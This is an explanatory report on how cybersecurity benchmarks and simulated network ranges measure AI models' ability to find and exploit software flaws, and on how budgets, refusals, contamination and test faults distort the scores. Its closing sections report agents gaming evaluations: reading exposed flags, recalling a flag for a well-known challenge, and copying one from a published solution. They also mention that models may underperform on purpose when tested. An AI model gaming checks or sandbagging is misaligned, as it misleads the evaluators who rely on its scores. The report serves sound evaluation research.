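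The two leading models had different strengths. GPT-5.5 exploited nearly twice as many kernel flaws as Mythos Preview, and the two models overlapped on only 91 flaws. An attacker with access to both could have exploited 157 + 120 − 91 = 186 flaws. An assessment of a single model can miss this kind of gain because it measures only what an attacker could do with that model.

Kernel flaws are the hardest of the three groups to exploit. Many programs use the kernel's memory at once, which makes its layout difficult to predict, and many of the flaws depend on precise timing. A failed attempt may also crash the whole machine and leave little trace of what went wrong. Wang and colleagues consider success on kernel flaws a particularly strong sign of advanced ability.

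With the defences on, Mythos Preview kept 29 per cent of its successes, equal to 5 per cent of the full collection, and Opus 4.6 kept none. For most purposes, the 5 per cent figure is more relevant because real software usually runs with such defences. Any quoted ExploitGym score should include the setting used.

Success rates depend heavily on how a test is designed. Mythos Preview achieved code execution on 18 of 41 V8 flaws (44 per cent) in ExploitBench, but on 17 of 185 (9 per cent) in ExploitGym with the defences on. ExploitBench supplied the patch, allowed three attempts and set no time limit. It also took its flaws from a public tracker of V8 exploits, so more of them were probably exploitable. Many of ExploitGym's V8 flaws came from automated testing, which often finds bugs that are of little use to an attacker. Nobody has a working exploit for every flaw in ExploitGym, so the highest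 achievable score is unknown.

The two-hour limit also lowers some scores. When Wang and colleagues extended it to six hours, Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes, but Mythos Preview kept adding successes well after the two-hour mark, with no clear levelling-off.

Later models have done much better. OpenAI gives the following success rates for the intended flaw.

| Model | ExploitGym |
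|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 28.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% |

Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of 898 flaws (17.5 per cent), but that figure is not directly comparable with those in the table. OpenAI used an updated version of the test with 869 flaws, kept the agents offline, and limited how much text its own models could produce rather than how long they could run. It tested Astra and Sol under the same conditions, so the 12-point gap between them is a sounder measure of progress. Anthropic likewise reports that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Opus 5 on both ExploitGym and ExploitBench.

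ExploitGym is also the better starting point for the Larch assessors. Larch is an ordinary program that opens files from strangers, like the video software FFmpeg, which ExploitGym includes. Wang and colleagues designed the test so that its users can supply or withhold the description, the patch and the triggering input separately. The assessors could give Heron the patch, withhold the triggering input, switch the defences on and allow 24 hours. The resulting score would reflect the criminals' task much more closely than any published score does.

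### SCONE-bench: counting the money

Anthropic's SCONE-bench measures success in dollars. Its targets are smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer funds according to fixed rules. A mistake in the rules can let an outsider take the money. The model is given a contract and must find the flaw itself, write an exploit and carry out the theft in a simulation. It gets eight attempts at each contract. Cheng and colleagues convert the stolen funds to dollars at the exchange rate on the day of the real theft and add up the results for all the contracts.

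The updated version has 12 contracts, all of which attackers exploited after every tested model's training cutoff. Mythos Preview was the only model to exploit all 12, and it took $35 million in total, about $15 million more than the next-best model.

Scoring exploits by the money taken helps in estimating harm. It distinguishes a theft of $1,000 from one of $10 million, which an ordinary success rate does not, and it gives a higher score to a model that takes more through the same flaw. But the amounts in smart contracts vary enormously, so the total mostly reflects the few largest. Suppose 11 contracts hold $100,000 each and a twelfth holds $20 million. A model that empties only the twelfth would appear about 18 times as capable as one that empties only the other 11, because it takes $20 million rather than $1.1 million.

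Something similar happened in the real results. Cheng and colleagues attribute most of Mythos Preview's lead to its success on every contract, including truebit, which only Opus 4.7 also exploited, and makina, which no other model exploited. It therefore helps to look at the number of contracts exploited as well as the total.

The same caution applies to the trend. Cheng and colleagues calculate that simulated takings have doubled every 0.7 months since Opus 4.5, compared with every 1.1 months before it. With only 12 contracts, exploiting one large contract for the first time can double a model's total, so the doubling time depends partly on how the money was distributed among them. The $35 million is also not a forecast of losses, because real attackers had already exploited these contracts and the total doesn't account for how many people would attempt such thefts.

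### SEC-bench Pro and SRE-Bench: the work before the exploit

Two more tests cover skills that an attacker often needs before writing an exploit. In SEC-bench Pro, the agent is told which part of the source code to search and what kind of flaw to look for, but it doesn't get the patch or the flaw's exact location. It has 90 minutes to produce an input that triggers the flaw, and doesn't have to exploit it. The full collection has 344 flaws: 103 in V8, 104 in Firefox's JavaScript engine and 137 in the Linux kernel.

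Lee and colleagues run each input on the vulnerable, patched and latest versions of the software, and an AI judge assesses the three results. GPT-5.5 solved 58 per cent of the tasks. OpenAI reports scores of 85.4 per cent for Astra and 79.1 per cent for Sol on an earlier edition with 183 browser flaws, using a stricter check of the cause of each crash. The two models' scores are much closer here than on the refreshed ExploitBench, where they also had to write the exploit.

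The tests of exploitation in V8 and Linux all supply source code, but the vendors of much commercial software never publish theirs. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026) cites US government data in which 46.5 per cent of the vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited come from such vendors. To attack software without its source code, a model must first reverse-engineer it, which means working out what the compiled code does.

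Their test, SRE-Bench, measures only that. Experts spent more than 5,000 hours writing 19 private programs, which they compiled into 262 versions, some with protections that make analysis harder. A model solves a version by completing all six tasks on it. With safeguards off and no limit on spending, Astra solved 88.0 per cent of the versions at the first attempt and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 82.1 per cent. With four attempts, they solved 99.2 and 98.1 per cent.

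Spence and colleagues also ran models with their public safeguards on and with fixed limits. In these runs, protecting the software cut Sol's average score from 4.69 tasks out of six to 2.50, and Astra's by only 0.10. Developers who rely on such protections to hide flaws in closed software should not expect them to hold back the strongest models. But a high score on SRE-Bench is not evidence that a model can write an exploit, because the researchers deliberately left exploitation out of the benchmark.

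### What each test covers

| Test | What it measures | What it does not measure |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Solving security puzzles in small programs | Work on large, real software; differences between current models |
| CVE-Bench | Exploiting known web flaws, usually in one step | Building an exploit from primitives; differences between current models |
| CyberGym | Triggering a flaw from a description | Anything an attacker gains after the crash |
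| ExploitBench | How far a model gets with a known V8 flaw and its patch, with defences on | Finding flaws; other software; differences between models that score 100 per cent |
| ExploitBench (June–August 2026) | Code execution through recent V8 flaws, including in official Chrome releases | Other software; small differences, since there are only 20 flaws |
| ExploitGym | Code execution through known flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and Linux, starting from a triggering input | Partial progress; Windows and phones; resistance to defences, unless the testers switch them on |
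| SCONE-bench | Finding and exploiting flaws in smart contracts, in dollars taken | Attacks on other software; typical performance, since a few contracts dominate the total |
| SEC-bench Pro | Finding and triggering a flaw in browser engines and Linux, given its type and rough location | Exploitation |
| SRE-Bench | Understanding compiled programs without source code | Finding or exploiting vulnerabilities |

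## Testing against unknown flaws and whole networks

By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had saturated most of the benchmarks Anthropic relied on. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, give this as one reason for testing models on zero-days. Their other reason is that a model may remember an old flaw, as OpenAI suspected Astra did on ExploitBench. Nobody has written up a zero-day, so a model that finds one can't have read about it beforehand. The search is also useful because software makers can fix the flaws it finds.

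Assessors have also begun to test models on whole simulated networks. AISI's newest network has no planted way in, so the main difficulty, as in a zero-day test, is that nobody knows beforehand whether the model can succeed.

### Tests without an answer key

Suppose Larch's makers fix the thumbnail flaw and want to know whether Heron can break into the patched version. Heron makes 100 attempts and finds nothing. In a test on a flaw that somebody has already exploited, 100 failures would suggest that Heron lacked the skill. In the patched version, there may be no flaw left to find, or one so obscure that Heron finds it on average once in 1,000 attempts. If there is such a flaw, Heron would miss it about 90 per cent of the time in 100 attempts (0.999^100), and 37 per cent of the time even in 1,000. The makers can therefore report how many attempts failed, but not that Larch is safe from Heron.

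Success rates have a similar problem, because nobody knows the highest possible score. If Heron breaks into 30 of 100 such programs, it may have broken into every exploitable one or only a third of them. Comparing Heron with Wren avoids this problem if both attack the same versions. Once the makers have repaired the flaws Heron found, the next model faces a harder target and may have been trained on reports of the old flaws. Assessors can keep a frozen copy of each program for later comparisons, but the copy gradually becomes a test of known flaws.

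Unknown flaws are also harder to grade because they have no patched version. With a known flaw, a grader can run the model's input on the vulnerable and patched versions and compare the results. For memory errors, Carlini and colleagues use a tool that detects forbidden memory access as the program runs. When Anthropic sent Firefox's developers 112 bugs that Claude Opus 4.6 had found, all 112 turned out to be real. No such tool exists for logic flaws, such as a login page that lets people in without a password, because the program does nothing that a machine can detect as an error. Somebody has to work out what the programmers intended. Another solution is to give the model a goal that is easy to check, such as obtaining a particular secret, and let it choose the method.

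These tests can also take a long time to build. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing its latest network, Zero Energy, and that models solved it the first time AISI used it.

### Anthropic's search for zero-days

Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview in containers cut off from the internet, each holding a program and its source code. In a one-paragraph prompt, they essentially asked it to find a vulnerability. They gave each agent a different file to start from, so that hundreds of agents would not all report the same bug, and began with the files the model had rated most likely to contain one. A final agent read each report and judged whether the bug was real and important.

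About a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The worst was a 27-year-old flaw that lets an outsider crash a machine over the network. The run that found it cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn against quoting that figure alone, because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. An attacker seeking such a flaw should expect to pay for the whole search.

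Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg that years of automated testing had missed, in several hundred runs that cost about $10,000. Carlini and colleagues think this flaw would be hard to turn into a working exploit. The flaw it found in OpenBSD produced only a crash. Both discoveries are impressive, but neither shows that Mythos Preview could take control of the program it had studied.

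That evidence comes from FreeBSD, another operating system. Mythos Preview searched for several hours, with no human help after the first request, and produced an exploit that gives an outsider complete control of a file server. The flaw was 17 years old, and several standard defences happened not to protect the affected code. An outside company had also got the older Opus 4.6 to exploit the flaw, but only with human guidance.

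Mythos Preview had less success against the Linux kernel. It found flaws there that an attacker could trigger from another machine, but several thousand scans produced no working remote exploit. It did write exploits that give full control of a machine to an attacker who already has a restricted account on it, in nearly a dozen cases by combining two, three or four vulnerabilities. Such exploits would be useful to a criminal who has just taken over Larch's restricted account. The model also found a flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps a cloud provider's customers apart, but failed to exploit it.

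A more systematic test covered roughly 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic ran each model once on each of about 7,000 entry points, the places where a program accepts outside data, and graded the worst crash on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each reached the third level once and went no higher. Mythos Preview reached the fifth level, full control over what the program does next, on ten fully patched targets. The number of successes and the programs they affect are more informative for assessing risk than the success rate of about 0.14 per cent, because a zero-day in one widely used program is useful to an attacker however many searches failed elsewhere.

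Outsiders could check very little of this in April, because software makers had patched fewer than 1 per cent of the flaws and Anthropic was keeping the rest secret. It published cryptographic fingerprints of some of its reports on the secret flaws. Once a report comes out, anyone can compute its fingerprint and confirm that Anthropic had the document in April. Until then, readers have to take the company's word for how serious the flaws are.

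Anthropic hired professional reviewers to check the model's severity ratings. They agreed exactly with the model on 89 per cent of 198 reports and were within one level on 98 per cent. Carlini and colleagues estimate that if this rate holds for the remaining findings, Anthropic has found over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities and thousands more of high severity. The rate may well not hold, because Anthropic sends its reviewers the bugs it has already ranked as most severe, and the model may be less accurate about the others.

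The degree of human help also varied. Mythos Preview found its browser flaws and built the first exploits by itself, but researchers then helped it make some of them more powerful. In another case, Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for a remote exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning. This is an anecdote, not an uplift study, but it fits RAND's later finding that an agent can do the work for a novice.

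### OpenAI's expert-led runs

The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level* describes OpenAI's tests of Astra, led by security experts, against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra combined several flaws into an exploit that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer. In separate testing, it found and combined operating-system flaws to go from an ordinary account to full control of the machine.

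Astra took 29 hours to exploit the browser and another 12 to adapt the exploit to the slightly different official release. ExploitBench leaves out this kind of adaptation. Under a two-hour limit like ExploitGym's, the browser run would have counted as a failure. Astra also broke the operating system's kernel within 12 hours.

One success proves that an attack is possible, but it doesn't show how often Astra would succeed or how it would do without an expert in charge. The second question matters a lot for scenarios involving novices. An expert who only chooses the target and checks the result contributes little to the attack, but steering the model away from dead ends may save it days. OpenAI concludes in its system card that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step", and rates it Critical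 partly for that reason. That wording doesn't rule out a person guiding some of the steps.

### Irregular's three suites

Irregular tested Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on a larger set of targets. Its FrontierCyber suite has 226 challenges on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. Each challenge has a goal that a grader can verify, but no planted flaw or prepared route. Some require a zero-day, while others can be solved by exploiting a known flaw in a realistic set-up, so solving a challenge does not always mean discovering a new flaw.

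| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All 226 challenges | 34 solved (15%) | 86 solved (38%) |

Astra solved two and a half times as many challenges as Sol on the same versions of the targets, so the comparison between the models is sound. The difficulty labels are less convincing. Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Irregular had to predict the difficulty because there were no known solutions to measure it by, and what looks hard to a human expert may not be hard for a model. I would therefore give more weight to a model's total than to a claim that it has "reached Hard".

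The zeros in the Elite row are ambiguous for the same reason as the patched Larch result. Those targets may be too hard for Astra, may need more attempts, or may be impossible to break into.

Irregular describes three of Astra's zero-days in general terms while the software makers work on fixes. One gave control of the server process in a widely used database. Another let an app exceed its permissions on an up-to-date phone. The third ran code inside a common browser, but Irregular had switched off the browser's content sandbox.

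Irregular concludes that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". But OpenAI's expert-led runs succeeded against targets that OpenAI called hardened, including a browser with its sandbox on. The experts' help, the length of the runs or the choice of targets might explain the difference. An assessor who quotes only one of these findings will overstate or understate what Astra can do.

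Irregular's second suite, CyScenarioBench, tests whether a model can carry out a multi-stage attack, including planning and recovering from mistakes. Astra had an average success rate of 59 per cent, against 27 per cent for Sol, and completed nine of the ten scenarios at least once. Repeated attempts let Astra complete more scenarios than its average success rate would suggest, but an attacker can try again only if the first failure doesn't alert anyone.

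The third suite, the Atomic Challenges, has 22 short tasks on separate skills. Astra solved 20 of them at least once.

| Average success | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

Astra never failed in the first two categories, which are now saturated, so both tasks it couldn't solve must be evasion tasks. Evasion scores barely changed between two models whose FrontierCyber scores differ enormously. If that holds more widely, the risk to defenders who watch their networks closely has risen less than the exploitation scores suggest. However, the network tests that have attracted the most attention included no such defenders.

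### The Last Ones

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the 32-step network attack that AISI calls The Last Ones. AISI planted the route, so it can count how many steps each run completes.

Mythos Preview finished three of the ten runs AISI gave it. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next-best model at the time. The three finished runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it completed across all ten, so the other seven must have averaged about 18, a little over halfway.

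GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish the range, in two of its ten runs according to gentic.news, or three according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. A difference of one run in ten should not change anyone's judgement of a model. The Yellow article also reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished six out of ten, so it matters which version of a model an assessment covers.

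Each run had a budget of 100 million tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached that limit, so AISI expects that a larger budget would have raised its score. However, the network was an easy target because it had no defenders or defensive tools, and models faced no penalty for actions that would set off alarms in a real company. AISI therefore limited its conclusion to small, weakly defended networks that the attacker has already got into. It also warned that undefended ranges would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models.

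A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on industrial equipment. Mythos Preview failed it in April, but the model got stuck in the ordinary computer network that comes before the equipment, so AISI did not conclude that it was bad at attacking such equipment. The later version completed the range in three of ten tries, according to Yellow.

### Zero Energy

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the harder range that followed, which represents the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI built the range with SpecterOps, a US security company, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. According to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, the reviewers found no complete route to the goal.

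The company's Windows machines belong to three separately administered groups, for corporate work, management and research. Help Net Security lists protections including a dedicated computer for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software on each machine that looks for attacks. The agent starts on its own computer, connected to the network but without an account or password. It has to gain administrative control of the research group, and proves it by recovering the scrambled form in which Windows stores the chief administrator's password. It receives no guidance beyond this objective.

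| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs solved | None | 11 of 11 completed | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median run used 73 million tokens, below the token limit that had stopped most of Mythos Preview's attempts on the easier range. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy.

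Neither Astra model failed a completed run on the range, so success rate no longer distinguishes them. The newer model needed about 36 per cent of the time and 39 per cent of the money that the older one did, so an attacker with a fixed budget could use it to attack about two and a half times as many networks.

#### What made the network easier

AISI had meant the models to start outside the network and take over an exposed machine first. Because of a mistake in the set-up of the range's router, they could instead reach protected internal services from their starting computer, though they still had no password. AISI calls this a position of "assumed compromise". The results therefore show much more about what each model could do inside the network than about whether it could have got in from outside.

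The mistake also shows a weakness of tests without an answer key. If AISI had planned a route, it could have compared each run with it and noticed at once that the models were skipping the first stage. When any route counts as a solution, somebody has to read the records of the runs to find out whether the model got past the defences or exploited a flaw in the test.

The other gaps concern defences. Zero Energy's machines had automatic protection, but there were no human or AI security staff to respond to warnings. A run of 15 hours, let alone 42, would give a security team plenty of time to notice something. AISI had also switched off a set of Windows protections, including Credential Guard, which shields login secrets from theft, because they did not work well in the simulation. The machines lacked any patches issued from September 2026 onwards, although AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November.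 The missing patches might have closed some of the flaws the models used.

OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off as well, so the 12 out of 12 doesn't describe what a customer of the public model could do.

Zero Energy was also small and tidy, with no cloud services and no real employees. The tidiness and lack of employees probably made it harder to attack in some respects, because employees open malicious attachments and reuse passwords, and old, forgotten servers give an attacker more ways in. But most companies now depend on cloud services for logins and security, and a model that can defeat a Windows network on a company's own premises may not do as well against those services.

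#### Why AISI calls the result a floor

Despite these limits, AISI describes its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", for two reasons. First, it did not try everything that might have helped the models, such as a better harness, a larger budget or a human directing the agent. Second, the models formed hypotheses about unfamiliar systems, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, drawing on cryptography and the inner workings of the operating system. AISI had not seen this on its earlier ranges, and takes it as a sign that the models could solve problems that Zero Energy did not contain.

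The first reason seems right to me, but more help can't push a success rate above 100 per cent. On this network it could only make the attacks faster or cheaper, so any gain in success rate would have to show up on harder networks. The second reason is more of a judgement, because original research on one network suggests a general ability, but only a test on another network can confirm it.

The floor applies only to the models' ability. Their success rate against real companies could be lower, because the test gave them a head start and had no defenders. The NCSC cautioned that the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. To settle part of this question, AISI plans a new version of the range that isolates its networks more strictly and has two starting positions, one outside and one inside. It also plans to test other companies' models.

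### Comparing a network test with an exploit test

In ExploitGym, the agent never has to decide what to attack. On a network, it must choose among many machines, recognise when something it learnt on one will help with another, and abandon routes that lead nowhere. Of the tests discussed so far, only whole-network tests measure these abilities together. They also show the cost of a whole sequence of steps, which is more useful for estimating harm than the price of a single exploit. However, the $168 figure for Zero Energy excludes the cost of getting in and staying hidden.

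The drawback of this realism is that the result doesn't show which ability was responsible. Suppose Heron reaches a company's file server in 12 of 20 runs, each time with a password that somebody left in a configuration file. Its 60 per cent success rate wouldn't show whether it can write an exploit. Failures can mislead in the same way. In Cooling Tower, a problem in the office network kept Mythos Preview from reaching the industrial equipment, so its failure didn't show whether it could attack that equipment. An exploit test can avoid this problem by starting the model at the stage in question.

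An exploit test also covers more targets than a network test. Twelve successes on Zero Energy all come from one network, so testers can't infer from them how the model would do on another. ExploitGym covers well over a hundred projects, and testers can turn defences on or off to see what changes. On a network, a model that meets a new defence may take another route, so its success rate depends on every alternative route as well as on the defence.

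For the Larch scenario, assessors could copy the network of a typical small company and run Heron on it 20 times without the March patch and 20 times with it. If Heron reached the file server in 14 runs without the patch and only 2 with it, Heron would depend mainly on the exploit, and faster patching would prevent most of the harm. If Heron still reached the server in 13 runs with the patch, it would have plenty of other ways to get to the files, and the company would need to look beyond Larch for protection.

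## Getting a model's full performance and a valid score

A score can be too low because something held the model back, or too high because the model succeeded without the ability that the testers wanted to measure. If Heron never reaches the file server in its 20 runs on the Larch company's network, it may lack the skill, or a safety filter may have stopped it at the first command. If it succeeds in 14 runs, it may have exploited the March flaw, or it may have read the answer in a file that the testers forgot to protect. Both errors can occur in one test and partly cancel out, leaving a plausible but wrong score.

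### Safeguards and refusals

GPT-5.5 exploited 120 flaws in ExploitGym with OpenAI's filters off. When Wang and colleagues turned the default filters back on and used an ordinary prompt, it exploited none. That score doesn't measure the model's skill, because the filters blocked 88.2 per cent of attempts before the agent had used any tools, and the other attempts never got beyond looking around.

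Turning off the filters doesn't remove refusals that a model learnt in training. GPT-5.4 still refused 36 of the 898 tasks. It solved 54, which is 6.0 per cent counting refusals as failures and 6.3 per cent excluding them. Even if it had solved all 36, it would have reached 10.0 per cent, still below GPT-5.5's 13.4 per cent, so refusals explain only part of the gap between the two models.

On other tests, the treatment of refusals matters more. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 48.44 per cent, or 63.46 per cent after adjusting for refusals. SecureBio, a research organisation that also tested Astra, adjusts for refusals by leaving out the questions a model refuses. If OpenAI did the same, Astra refused about 24 per cent of the questions. The adjusted score is accurate only if Astra would have done equally well on the questions it refused, which is doubtful because the questions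 that sound most dangerous may also be the hardest.

A developer can avoid this guesswork by testing a helpful-only version, trained to help with requests that the public version would refuse. This training can also change the model's skill. Astra's helpful-only version scored 0.45 on one biology test, against 0.42 for the ordinary version, but 0.35 on another, against 0.40 for the ordinary version. OpenAI reported the higher score on each test, which is sensible when the aim is to find out how much a model can do. Outside evaluators usually depend on the developer for access to such a version.

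A model may also recognise that it is in a test or underperform on purpose, and removing safeguards doesn't correct for either.

### Tokens, time and early stopping

A model that runs out of tokens scores zero, the same as a model that could not start the task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, an AISI study, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave ten models up to 50 million tokens per attempt at 71 capture-the-flag tasks. All ten were still improving at the limit. AISI reports that models solved about 8 per cent of its narrow cyber tasks only when the budget was at least 10 million tokens. AISI's estimates of how long a task models can complete come from runs of 2.5 million tokens, so they probably understate the models' ability.

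Small budgets also distort comparisons between old and new models. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two of five attempts. Newer models had more cyber tasks within reach, particularly hard ones, and solved them more consistently. A test that stops every model early may miss much of that improvement.

However, more tokens don't help every model. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that an unnamed model regularly hit its token limit on Cybench, yet made only a negligible gain with a much larger budget. Lee and Brumley likewise found that failed attempts on V8 flaws did not cluster at the 300-turn limit. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), success on Cybench rose with spending, but Claude Opus 4.8 came first on a test of defensive work with roughly a tenth as many tokens as the DeepSeek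 models.

Testers can distinguish these cases by plotting successes against tokens used. If the curve is still rising at the token limit, the score is only a lower bound. If it is flat, more tokens are unlikely to help in that harness, although a different harness might. McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing the whole curve, because results at high token budgets are informative about well-funded attackers and results at low budgets about poorer ones.

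A single score should at least be reported with its budget. *CT0* (2026) allows each model one attempt at Cybench, with at most five steps and no extended thinking, and argues that a score without a stated budget measures the budget as much as the model. The criminals in the Larch scenario have €1 million, so a test that stops after a few dollars' worth of tokens would measure what much poorer attackers could do.

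Some models stop long before the time limit. Claude Opus 4.7 spent an average of 14 minutes on each ExploitGym task, out of the two hours allowed, while the older Opus 4.6 spent 67. Opus 4.7 exploited seven of the intended flaws, fewer than half as many as Opus 4.6. Wang and colleagues read the records and found that Opus 4.7 often judged a flaw unexploitable and gave up. Some of those judgements may have been right, since not every flaw in the collection has a known working exploit.

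ExploitBench's "nudged" variant is meant to prevent early stopping. The harness sends a reminder when a model has gone 50 turns without submitting anything for grading, when it has used three quarters of its turns, and when it stops on its own. The table shows the number of flaws, out of 41, on which each model reached at least each stage.

| | Confined primitives, standard | Confined primitives, nudged | Code execution, standard | Code execution, nudged |
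|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 35 | 37 | 18 | 16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

The reminders helped GPT-5.5 a great deal. Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse with them, but those runs also had about three times as many technical failures that ended an attempt early, so the wording of the reminders may not be the cause. With OpenAI's own harness, Codex, GPT-5.5 reached confined primitives on 20 flaws at about a fifth of the cost of the standard harness.

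Lee and Brumley use the runs without reminders for their main results, because a model that follows instructions well could gain from reminders without being any better at exploitation. This is a good rule for ranking models, but an assessor measuring how dangerous a model is should use whichever harness produces its best performance, since a determined attacker will do the same.

### Faults in the test software

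The scripts that run a test can distort a score more than any budget can. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight cybersecurity question sets using ten models. The software for one set cut off each response at the first line break. Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so its answer was lost and the software marked the empty result as wrong. Fixing this and giving the model enough room to finish raised its score by 85.9 percentage points.

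Berriche and colleagues also looked for wrong answer keys by running an automated checker on 998 questions where most models disagreed with the official answer. It found that the official answer was wrong on 238. This 24 per cent is not an estimate of the error rate for the whole collection, because they checked only questions that already looked suspicious. When they ran all the tests with standardised settings, nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the ranking on at least one benchmark.

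These collections test knowledge and analysis, so the figures don't apply to exploit tests, but the same kinds of fault can occur there. A harness that cuts off a long command or misreads a tool's output could turn a success into a failure, and the score alone wouldn't reveal it.

### Remembered flaws

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes material from the test. OpenAI gives an example from ExploitBench, on which Astra got a perfect score. Astra received the description and patch for CVE-2023-6702 but failed to exploit that flaw. It then recalled another published flaw, CVE-2024-0517, and used it to achieve arbitrary code execution.

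Cheng and colleagues report that CVE-2023-6702 is also the flaw for which Mythos Preview wrote its unusually reliable exploit. Code execution earns full marks on the task, so the two attempts would get the same score, but only Mythos Preview's attempt showed that a model could exploit the flaw it had been given.

ExploitBench rearranges memory between rounds, so addresses copied from an old write-up don't work. Lee and Brumley saw models recall general techniques, as a human specialist would, but they don't claim to have ruled out recall of whole exploits. Astra's case shows a remaining gap, since proving that the attacker's code ran doesn't prove which flaw let it run.

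The usual remedy is to test on flaws disclosed after the model's training cutoff, as OpenAI's refreshed ExploitBench and Anthropic's SCONE-bench do. These test sets tend to be small, and they go out of date as soon as developers train new models on later data. Internet access can spoil them even sooner. An earlier study, CTFusion, found that web search raised an agent's score from 12.59 to 24.07 per cent, and that several of the flags the agent submitted came from published solutions.

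A company that never fixed CVE-2024-0517 has good reason to worry about a model that has memorized how to exploit it. But the criminals in the Larch scenario need an exploit within a day of a new patch, and memory of old flaws is weak evidence that a model could write a new exploit that quickly.

### When the model uses a different flaw

Mythos Preview captured 226 flags in ExploitGym but used the intended flaw for only 157 of them. GPT-5.5 captured 210 and used the intended flaw for 120. Mythos Preview leads by 31 per cent on intended successes but by only 8 per cent on flags, so the apparent gap between the models depends largely on the measure.

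Wang and colleagues read the records of these unintended successes. Usually the agent had noticed a more useful flaw close to the one it was studying and switched to that. Less often, it decided that the supplied flaw was unexploitable and searched the program for another one.

These successes give a software maker no information about the bug in question, and they make comparisons between models unfair. If each model can attack any flaw, the models are no longer doing the same task, and some may already have information about other flaws in old software.

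But a real attacker would take any of these routes, and finding a second flaw without help may well take more skill than exploiting one the testers supplied. Wang and colleagues leave these successes out of their main score but call them an important sign of capability.

The best course is to publish both counts and check whether the unintended routes would exist outside the test. For Larch, the results might be sorted like this:

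| How Heron got in | Can it exploit the March flaw? | Does this show a danger to companies? |
|---|---|---|
| Through the March flaw | Yes | Yes, to those without the patch |
| Through an unknown flaw nearby | Not shown | Yes, even to those with the patch |
| Through a 2023 flaw found only in old versions | Not shown | Only to those still running an old version |
| By reading a flag that the testers left unprotected | Not shown | No |

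An AI judge can put a success in the wrong row. When Wang and colleagues checked 58 attempts, one judge, Claude Opus 4.6, wrongly accepted two of the 28 exploits that used an unrelated flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 was also the only judge for Mythos Preview's runs, while two judges assessed most other models' successes and humans settled disagreements. At the same error rate, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be mistakes, too few to change its lead, although a rate based on 28 cases is very uncertain.

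### How agents actually get the flag

In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (August 2026) looked for the same problem in capture-the-flag exercises. They gathered 1,435 attempts by six models at 240 challenges from four collections, including Cybench. They reconstructed each run from its log, found when the flag first appeared, and checked whether a genuine attack on the target had come before it.

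| Origin of the 1,056 recovered flags | Share |
|---|---|
| An attack that the agent carried out | 72.9% |
| Reasoning that human reviewers confirmed | 10.9% |
| Neither | 16.2% |

Most of the unsupported flags (151 cases) were exposed, so an agent could read them without exploiting anything. Only 17 came from memory or outside sources. Hiding the flags better would therefore have corrected these scores much more than writing new challenges would.

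In one of the 17 cases, DeepSeek V4 Pro could not download the program it was supposed to examine, remarked that the challenge was well known, and produced the correct flag anyway. In another, Claude Opus 4.8 could not reach its target and copied the flag from the organisers' published solution, which it found online. Ordinary scoring counts both runs as solved, although neither agent interacted with the system it was meant to attack.

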